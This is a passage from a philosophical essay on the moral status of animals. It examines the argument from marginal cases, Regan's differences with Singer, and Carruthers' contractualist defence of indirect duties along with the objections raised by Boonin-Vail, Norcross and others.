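Regan also imagines a few extraterrestrials who are moral agents only because of a genetic accident. These individuals surely have rights, even though the rest of their species are not moral agents. Nobis replies that they may still belong to the kind "moral agent", since a kind need not be a species. But this defence makes Cohen's view look arbitrary, because the extraterrestrials now qualify through their own abilities and the infant through its species, and Cohen would have to explain why either is enough.

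Nobis has two stronger objections of his own:

- Belonging to a kind does not usually give someone the rights of its typical members. Human beings are the kind of being that can run their own lives, but we do not let a two-year-old run hers. In the same way, a potential doctor has no right to practise medicine.
- Every individual belongs to many kinds. You and a dog are both conscious beings whose lives can go well or badly. If an infant can inherit rights from adults of its kind, it is unclear why the dog cannot inherit them from you.

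Cohen could answer the first objection by pointing out that the rights in Nobis's examples are rights to do things that require skill to do safely, while a right not to be tortured requires none. But the only ability an infant needs to benefit from that right is the ability to suffer, which the dog has too. The second objection is harder to answer, because Cohen has to say why species is the kind that matters. He could say that being human matters in itself, and the argument from marginal cases cannot refute this, since all the humans in question are human. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* observes that few people are now willing to claim this. Making that claim would also mean giving up Kant's own explanation, which appeals to reason and not to species.

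The Kant scholar Allen Wood still bases moral consideration on reason, but he doesn't require a being to be fully rational now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we owe direct moral consideration to beings that potentially have a rational nature, once had one, or have part of one or the conditions necessary for it. Potential covers most infants, and past reason covers someone with advanced dementia. Neither covers a person born with so severe a disability that she will never reason. She qualifies only because she has part of a rational nature, such as desires and feelings. But many animals have these too, so if Wood's account covers every human of this sort, it also covers many animals. This is consistent with Wood's aim, which is for Kantians to give animals direct consideration, but it means his account can't be used to keep duties to animals indirect.

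### Objections to the comparison

Korsgaard accepts direct duties to animals but thinks the argument from marginal cases is a bad argument for them. In her book *Fellow Creatures*, she objects that it treats a living thing as a collection of properties, as if we could subtract reason from a human being and be left with something like a dog. A dog's instincts equip it to live as a dog, but a human being whose reason is badly damaged does not have a dog's way of life to fall back on. An infant is a person at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of being that lacks reason, and Korsgaard thinks that moral standing belongs to the one whose whole life it is.

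Her point about infants is a good one and explains why we should not treat a baby as if it would always be a baby. It does less to explain how we should treat people who never become able to reason. She could say that they are still rational beings whose development has gone wrong, but then she would have to explain, as Cohen does, why their kind matters more than their own abilities. Her point about ways of life is also compatible with the argument. It shows that dogs and humans need different things to live well, but not that pain matters less when a dog feels it.

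Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability, objects to comparing people like Sesha with animals. She thinks philosophers who do so usually know very little about such people. Sesha cannot speak, but she loves music and is deeply attached to the people around her. Kittay also believes that human relationships give people a moral standing that does not depend on their abilities. In her view, anyone who treats Sesha as less than a person fails to see that she is somebody's daughter.

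Kittay is right that such comparisons can do harm. Someone who hears that a disabled person is like a pig may think less of the person instead of more of the pig, and Frey's conclusion shows that this worry is justified. Her warning about ignorance is also a reason to doubt confident claims that a particular human has no more mental life than a particular animal. But the argument requires only that some humans lack the ability whose absence supposedly excludes all animals, not that Sesha resemble a pig in every way. Relationships can explain why Kittay owes her daughter more than a stranger does, but they are a less promising basis for moral standing, because we can wrong an abandoned child even if nobody loves her.

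### Where Regan and Singer part

Singer and Regan both think we owe duties directly to animals, but Regan rejects Singer's utilitarianism. He compares the individual in a utilitarian theory to a cup that holds sweet and bitter liquids. The sweeter the contents the better, but the cup itself has no value. In the same way, he argues, utilitarians value an individual's satisfactions and disvalue its frustrations but place no value on the individual.

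Regan illustrates the danger with his Aunt Bea, who is old, rich and bad-tempered, and wants to go on living. He will inherit her money. If he has her killed now, with the help of a corrupt doctor, he can give a large sum to a children's hospital, which will make many children and parents happier. Nobody is likely to find out, and he expects to enjoy his share without guilt. If the overall result is better, he says, a utilitarian must conclude that the killing was his duty.

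A utilitarian can reply that people who plan secret murders are bad at predicting the results, and that we are all safer if nobody thinks this way. Both points are true, but Regan can suppose that this time the prediction is correct. The utilitarian could also give great weight to Aunt Bea's wish to live, but if the killing helps enough children, their interests will outweigh even a very strong wish. The utilitarian then has to accept the killing or give up the theory. Regan's view rules out the killing however many people benefit, and in this respect it is closer to Kant's.

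Regan and Singer disagree about painless killing even when only animals are concerned. In a passage of *Animal Liberation* quoted by Narveson, Singer says it is not arbitrary to value the life of a self-aware being who can plan ahead above the life of a being who cannot. Narveson explains this by saying that when a being with plans dies, it loses a kind of future that a being without plans does not have. In a 2009 newspaper interview, Singer said that the deaths of millions of chickens are not a tragedy on the same scale as the deaths of millions of people, because people have hopes for the future. Abolitionist Approach's *Challenging Peter Singer’s Paternity Claim* (2016) asks how this is not speciesism. Singer can answer that he applies the same standard to human beings, as his view of newborns shows, though many people will find that answer more objectionable than speciesism.

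Suppose that a farmer gives a calf a pleasant life, kills it without pain or fear, and replaces it with another calf that is just as happy. If the first calf had no plans for the future, a utilitarian would struggle to find anything wrong with this, because the second calf's happiness makes up for what the first one lost. Singer thought he could condemn the meat industry without settling such cases, because the animals that people actually eat nearly always suffer before they die. Regan would end even this kind of farming, because the farmer still treats each calf as a resource.

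## Can Carruthers' contract theory defend indirect duties?

Carruthers agrees with the critics that a moral theory must protect infants and senile people directly, and he thinks contractualism would be doomed if it could not. But he denies that such a theory must also protect animals directly. In *The Animals Issue* (1992) he tries to show that rational agents drawing up moral rules would give rights to every human being and to no animal, but would still condemn cruelty to animals.

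Carruthers defines a rational agent most clearly in a later essay, *Against the Moral Standing of Animals* (2012). A rational agent can govern its behaviour by universal rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and can think about the advantages and disadvantages of everyone's adopting a rule. He thinks that no known animal can do this, but he would give full standing to any that could. Although his theory of consciousness would probably deny conscious experience to most animals, he assumes in the essay that they suffer consciously, because he thinks his argument doesn't depend on whether they do.

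### Why the contract leaves animals out

In *Contractualism and Animals*, the fifth chapter of the book, Carruthers uses two models of the contract. In John Rawls's model, people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know the general facts of psychology and economics, but not their own sex, talents, desires or place in society. They have no moral beliefs, and each wants the best for himself. In T. M. Scanlon's model, the people are real and know who they are, but they all want to reach a free agreement. Moral rules are those that nobody with this aim could reasonably reject.

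In Rawls's model, any of the people choosing the rules might turn out to be poor or weak, so they all want rules that protect the poor and the weak. But none of them will turn out to be a dog, so they have no selfish reason to give dogs rights. Carruthers rejects the suggestion that some of the choosers should speak for animals, as a lawyer may speak for a pet in a dispute over a will. He argues that only people who already thought animals deserved protection would appoint such representatives, and the choosers are not supposed to have any moral beliefs yet.

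Scanlon's model includes people who love animals, who might want to reject any rule that ignores animals' interests. Carruthers thinks they could not reasonably do so. Other people care just as deeply about how everyone dresses or worships, and if strong feelings were enough to reject a rule, people could not agree on any rules. People can reasonably reject a rule only if it gives no weight to their own interests or lets others interfere in their lives at whim.

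In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan asks why people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance should know their species if they may not know their sex or intelligence. If they had to allow for being born as calves, they would choose rules that protected calves. Carruthers first objects that Regan treats the people behind the veil as souls waiting for bodies, when the veil is only a way of setting aside knowledge that would bias the choice. He admits that this doesn't answer Regan, since we can set aside our species as easily as our sex. His main reply is that if the contract covered animals, the theory could no longer explain why moral ideas arose or why we should care about them. The theory's explanation is that human beings construct morality in order to live together. Carruthers believes that we have an innate wish to justify our actions in terms that others could freely accept, and that we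 have it because it helped our species to survive.

Carruthers' contract theory may explain why morality began among creatures who could bargain with one another, but it does not settle whom their rules can protect. Carruthers himself gives rights to senile people, even though they, like calves, cannot take part in the bargaining.

Russow (1992), in *Animals in the Original Position*, defends Rawls more convincingly. Rawls's choosers care above all about being free to form and follow a plan of life. A calf has no such plan, so rules designed to protect that freedom do not apply to it. Russow accepts that they also do not apply to humans who will never form a plan. Rawls can accept this because his theory covers only justice and leaves room for other duties to these humans and to animals. Carruthers derives all of morality from the contract, so he can't appeal to duties outside it.

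In the 2012 essay, Carruthers adds that the veil hides only what people widely agree is morally irrelevant, and that most people think species is relevant. This doesn't answer Regan, who thinks most people are wrong about that. Carruthers also argues that on Scanlon's model women would veto a rule that favoured men, while nobody would have reason to veto a rule that favoured humans over animals. But infants can't veto anything either, so he still needs a separate argument for them.

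### Astrid and her cat

A contract theory can give animals some indirect protection through their owners or through people who care about them. Carruthers recognises that ownership gives little protection, since a man who is allowed to batter his own car would also be allowed to batter his own dog. Public concern seems more promising. The owner of a beautiful old building may have a duty not to deface it because many people care about it, and we might likewise have a duty not to distress animal lovers by mistreating animals.

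To test this idea, Carruthers imagines an astronaut called Astrid, who has left the solar system and will never have contact with anyone again. She has brought a cat and the *Mona Lisa*, which she owns. After some years she gets bored and uses the painting as a dartboard. Carruthers regrets her philistinism but does not think she does anything wrong. Then she ties the cat to the wall and throws darts at it. This is plainly wrong, yet no animal lover will ever find out. The feelings of other people therefore cannot explain the difference between the cat and the painting. Appealing to them also gives the wrong reason in ordinary cases, since most of us think cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the animal.

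In the seventh chapter, *Contractualism and Character*, Carruthers argues that some acts are wrong because of what they reveal about the person who does them. His example involves no suffering. Astrid's grandfather, who had often said he did not care what happened to his corpse, dies on board. Out of boredom, Astrid cuts up the corpse and feeds it to the cat. She harms nobody and violates no right, but she shows contempt for him or for humanity. She would have shown no such contempt if she had been adrift on a life-raft and had used the pieces as fishing bait.

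Carruthers then explains why people making a contract would care about character. Everyone sometimes needs help, for instance to start a car with a flat battery. But the contractors can't require everyone to help each person in need. If Carruthers lost his wallet and everyone gave him the bus fare, he would become a millionaire. So they agree that each of them should develop sympathy for others and a general readiness to help. Astrid shows that she lacks this sympathy when she throws darts at the cat.

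On Carruthers' theory, torturing an animal is wrong even if the torturer will never meet another human being. The contractors consider the effects of sympathy when they decide what sort of people to become. Anyone who then fails to become that sort of person has not done her share, whatever the consequences. Carruthers can therefore condemn a person who tortures an animal once and never again. This is difficult for Kant if cruelty is wrong because it dulls sympathy.

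Carruthers also defends Kant against the charge that his view makes kindness to animals mere practice for kindness to people. Someone who stops to help an injured dog normally does it for the dog's sake, and acting this way is part of having a sympathetic character. A theory can then explain why such a character is a virtue by how sympathetic people treat other people. Carruthers reads Kant as offering this kind of explanation, not describing kind people's motives. Because we act for the dog's sake, we easily come to think that the dog has moral standing, but Carruthers calls this an illusion.

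This is a good answer to the joke about practising, but it does not answer Regan's objection. A kind woman who came to believe the theory would keep treating the dog's pain as a reason to help it, while thinking that she owed the dog nothing. The theory also still leaves the harm to the dog out of its explanation of why cruelty is wrong.

### Rights for every human being

Suppose the grandfather is still alive but has become senile, and Astrid throws darts at him. Carruthers wants to say that she violates his rights. He considers letting the contractors choose on behalf of their families, as Rawls does, but on Scanlon's model some people know they will never have children. He also considers letting contractors insure themselves against senility. But some people would rather die quickly than live like that, and he doubts that the senile person would still be the same person as the contractor.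 He settles on two other arguments.

The slippery-slope argument starts from the fact that no sharp line separates a baby from an adult, or a forgetful old man from a senile one. If the rules gave rights only to rational agents, unscrupulous people could move the line to exclude those they thought stupid or deviant. A philosopher might suggest avoiding a line altogether by giving people rights in proportion to their rationality. Carruthers answers that most people are not theorists and need simple rules that are hard to abuse. The line between humans and animals is simple, and denying rights to chimpanzees is unlikely to help anyone persuade the public to exterminate a human minority.

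Carruthers' argument from social stability appeals to love. People care about their children and aged parents as much as they care about anything, and many could not bring themselves to obey rules that left these relatives without rights. Protecting the relatives out of respect for the people who love them would not be enough, because we protect cherished property in the same way. If you are trapped in a mine and the only way out before the weekend is to destroy a Mercedes parked across the entrance, you may destroy it, however much its owner loves it, but no parent would accept the same reasoning about a child.

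One objection is that many societies have practised infanticide and remained stable. Carruthers replies that custom and religion held those societies together, whereas modern people expect to debate their rules openly. He adds that most of these societies were close to starvation, so they may have killed infants to save other lives without denying that infants had rights. He compares their situation to that of two trapped divers who don't have enough oxygen for both, where one may kill the other to survive.

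The comparison with the divers might explain infanticide during a famine. The reply about custom is more troubling, because Carruthers says it is enough that denying infants rights would be disastrous "for us". If a prosperous traditional society could deny them rights without collapsing, his two arguments would give its infants no standing.

In the 2012 essay, Carruthers makes social stability his main argument and only refers back to the others. He also considers whether people's love for their pets might give pets rights in the same way. He answers that keeping pets may not be universal among humans, and that people are rarely as attached to pets as to relatives.

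### Factory farms, laboratories and other cultures

Carruthers' account of cruelty forbids very little. In *Contractualism and Character* he condemns people who hurt animals for fun or for trivial reasons, such as a driver who leaves an injured dog howling by the road because he is late for the hairdresser. Hunting for sport probably counts as cruel too. Killing an animal painlessly does not, since Carruthers thinks sympathy for someone who dies is mainly sympathy for the plans cut short, and an animal has no plans of that kind.

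Carruthers does not condemn factory farming or the testing of detergents on animals. He grants that cheaper meat and new shampoos are trivial benefits, but argues that the farm-hands and laboratory technicians are earning a living, which is not a trivial motive. They may stop noticing the animals' pain and still be kind to people. He also argues that concern for animals distracts us from starving human beings, and that we should try to "roll back the tide" of popular concern.

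Carruthers also accepts that the wrong of cruelty depends on culture. In Western countries, people treat pets as members of the family, and parents teach children about cruelty by telling them not to pull the cat's whiskers. So a Westerner who torments a cat shows a flaw in his character. In a society without these customs, people might slowly strangle a dog because they believe this improves the taste of the meat. Carruthers thinks these people may not be cruel, even though the dog suffers just as much as it would in a Western country.

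### Boonin-Vail's objections

David Boonin-Vail (1994), in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, accepts Carruthers' premises for the sake of argument and tries to show that they condemn factory farming. He begins with Carruthers' claim that animal lovers upset by what happens on farms can avoid thinking about it, which is what we would tell people upset by others' private sex lives. Boonin-Vail replies that the contractors know some people will think about it. A contractor who might turn out to be such a person would give up cheaper meat to avoid the distress. The contractor would not ban gay sex to avoid similar distress, because he might turn out to be gay and would then lose much more.

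William Robinson (1994) responded to this paper in *Commentary*. As Boonin-Vail summarises it, Robinson objected that the contractors cannot feel moral disgust at factory farming, since they have no moral beliefs, and that people generally feel less distress of other kinds when the suffering is out of sight. Boonin-Vail answered that the contractors can still foresee feeling moral disgust later. But Carruthers has a good reply to this in the 2012 essay, where he says that the contractors should not defer to people's moral beliefs about animals unless the contract itself would support those beliefs.

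Boonin-Vail has a stronger argument about the people who buy the meat. Even if the farm-hand needs his job, a shopper who chooses meat lasagne over vegetable lasagne gains only a little pleasure or convenience. Paying someone else to cause the suffering does not make her less indifferent to it, just as a man too squeamish to murder his wife is no better for hiring a killer. Robinson thought the contractors would have less to fear from indifferent people than from brutal ones. Boonin-Vail agreed, but pointed out that Carruthers already condemns the driver who is late for his appointment. Carruthers could say that ignoring a howling dog in front of you is worse than ignoring a chicken you never see. That might excuse a shopper who knows nothing about farming, but it is a poor excuse for one who knows how the chickens live and could easily buy something else.

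Carruthers gives senile people rights because this is good for rational agents. Boonin-Vail's last argument is that it is also good for rational agents if people treat animals as mattering for their own sake, so either both groups have direct standing or it is an illusion in both cases. Wilson (2001), in *Carruthers and the Argument from Marginal Cases*, likewise argues that a version of the theory that gives these humans direct status gives it to animals too.

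Robinson distinguished the two cases on the grounds that the contractors give humans rights but require only a kind character toward animals. Boonin-Vail accepted that humans would get more protection but insisted that a being either has direct standing or does not. Robinson's distinction helps Carruthers, since one can require people to be kind to animals without giving animals a right to kindness. But on this theory the contractors treat humans and animals differently because doing so suits the contractors.

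### Does the grandfather have the right kind of claim?

Carruthers denies that his theory makes infants and senile people second-class citizens, because the contractors give them the same rights as others, though for different reasons. He is correct that a right can be real even if people created it for other purposes. A government might protect tenants from eviction only because it feared riots, but a landlord who evicted a tenant would still violate the tenant's right. In the same way, a general rule can protect the grandfather on the rocket, although nobody there could riot and Astrid's cruelty could not extend to other people.

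Carruthers' theory gives the grandfather a direct right, but for the wrong reason. If Astrid threw darts at a rational passenger, she would break a rule that he himself would have insisted on for his own protection. If she threw them at her grandfather, she would break a rule that other people wanted because they feared for themselves or loved their own relatives. His pain no more justifies that rule than the cat's pain justifies the rule against cruelty. Regan complained that Kant explained the wrong done to a tortured child without mentioning the child's suffering, and Carruthers explains the grandfather's right in the same roundabout way.

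Norcross (2000), in *Three Approaches to the Ethical Status of Animals*, shows how much Carruthers' argument depends on these other people by imagining a birth defect that causes severe cognitive disability, turns the skin green and prevents any emotional bond between parents and child. We could deny these children rights without endangering anyone else, because nobody would mistake other people for them and no parents would rebel. Yet they differ from other children with the same disability only in their colour and in not being loved. Carruthers might reply that philosophers would soon point out that this was arbitrary, and people would then begin to doubt everyone else's rights. Norcross answers that philosophers make the same point about animals. Carruthers also cannot dismiss the case as unrealistic, since he defends his own example of Astrid by saying that we cannot belittle examples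 merely because they are imaginary.

### Does cruelty to animals spread to people?

Carruthers needs cruelty to animals to be linked to cruelty to people when a Westerner torments a cat, but not when the Westerner works on a factory farm. In 1992 he offered no studies to support this. He wrote that "the most brutal butcher" can be a loving parent, whereas Kant had told his students that butchers become hardened. In a note to the 2012 essay, Carruthers reports that an officer of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals told him the society had voluminous evidence of such a link. This is hearsay, but even Norcross grants that there is fairly strong evidence that cruelty to animals correlates with antisocial behaviour towards people.

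A correlation between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people gives little support to Kant's claim that the first causes the second, since the same people might have been cruel to both all along. The correlation fits Carruthers' view better, because he needs cruelty to animals only to reveal a bad character. But Norcross doubts that everyone who is wantonly cruel to animals is a danger to people, and he points out that the evidence does not apply to factory farms or to most laboratory experiments.

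Carruthers offers only an argument about farms and laboratories, not evidence. In *Contractualism and Character* he considers the objection that technicians who hurt animals every day may grow insensitive to suffering in general. He replies that people are more discriminating than that, partly because most animals look and behave differently from human beings. This is plausible for chickens, but a laboratory dog looks just like a pet dog, and on his view tormenting a pet would show a cruel character. If the work does harden people, his own theory gives the contractors a reason to object to it.

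Norcross doubts that we should wait for such evidence before condemning cruelty. If we discovered that Mother Teresa had routinely tortured cats for fun, we would be dismayed that someone so compassionate towards people could be so callous towards animals, because we already think such callousness is wrong in itself. We would not conclude that torturing cats is sometimes all right, or that she must have been a danger to people. Carruthers can say that our culture has taught us to react this way. But he offers his theory as one that fits our firm moral convictions, and here he can make it fit only by dismissing part of what we believe as an illusion.
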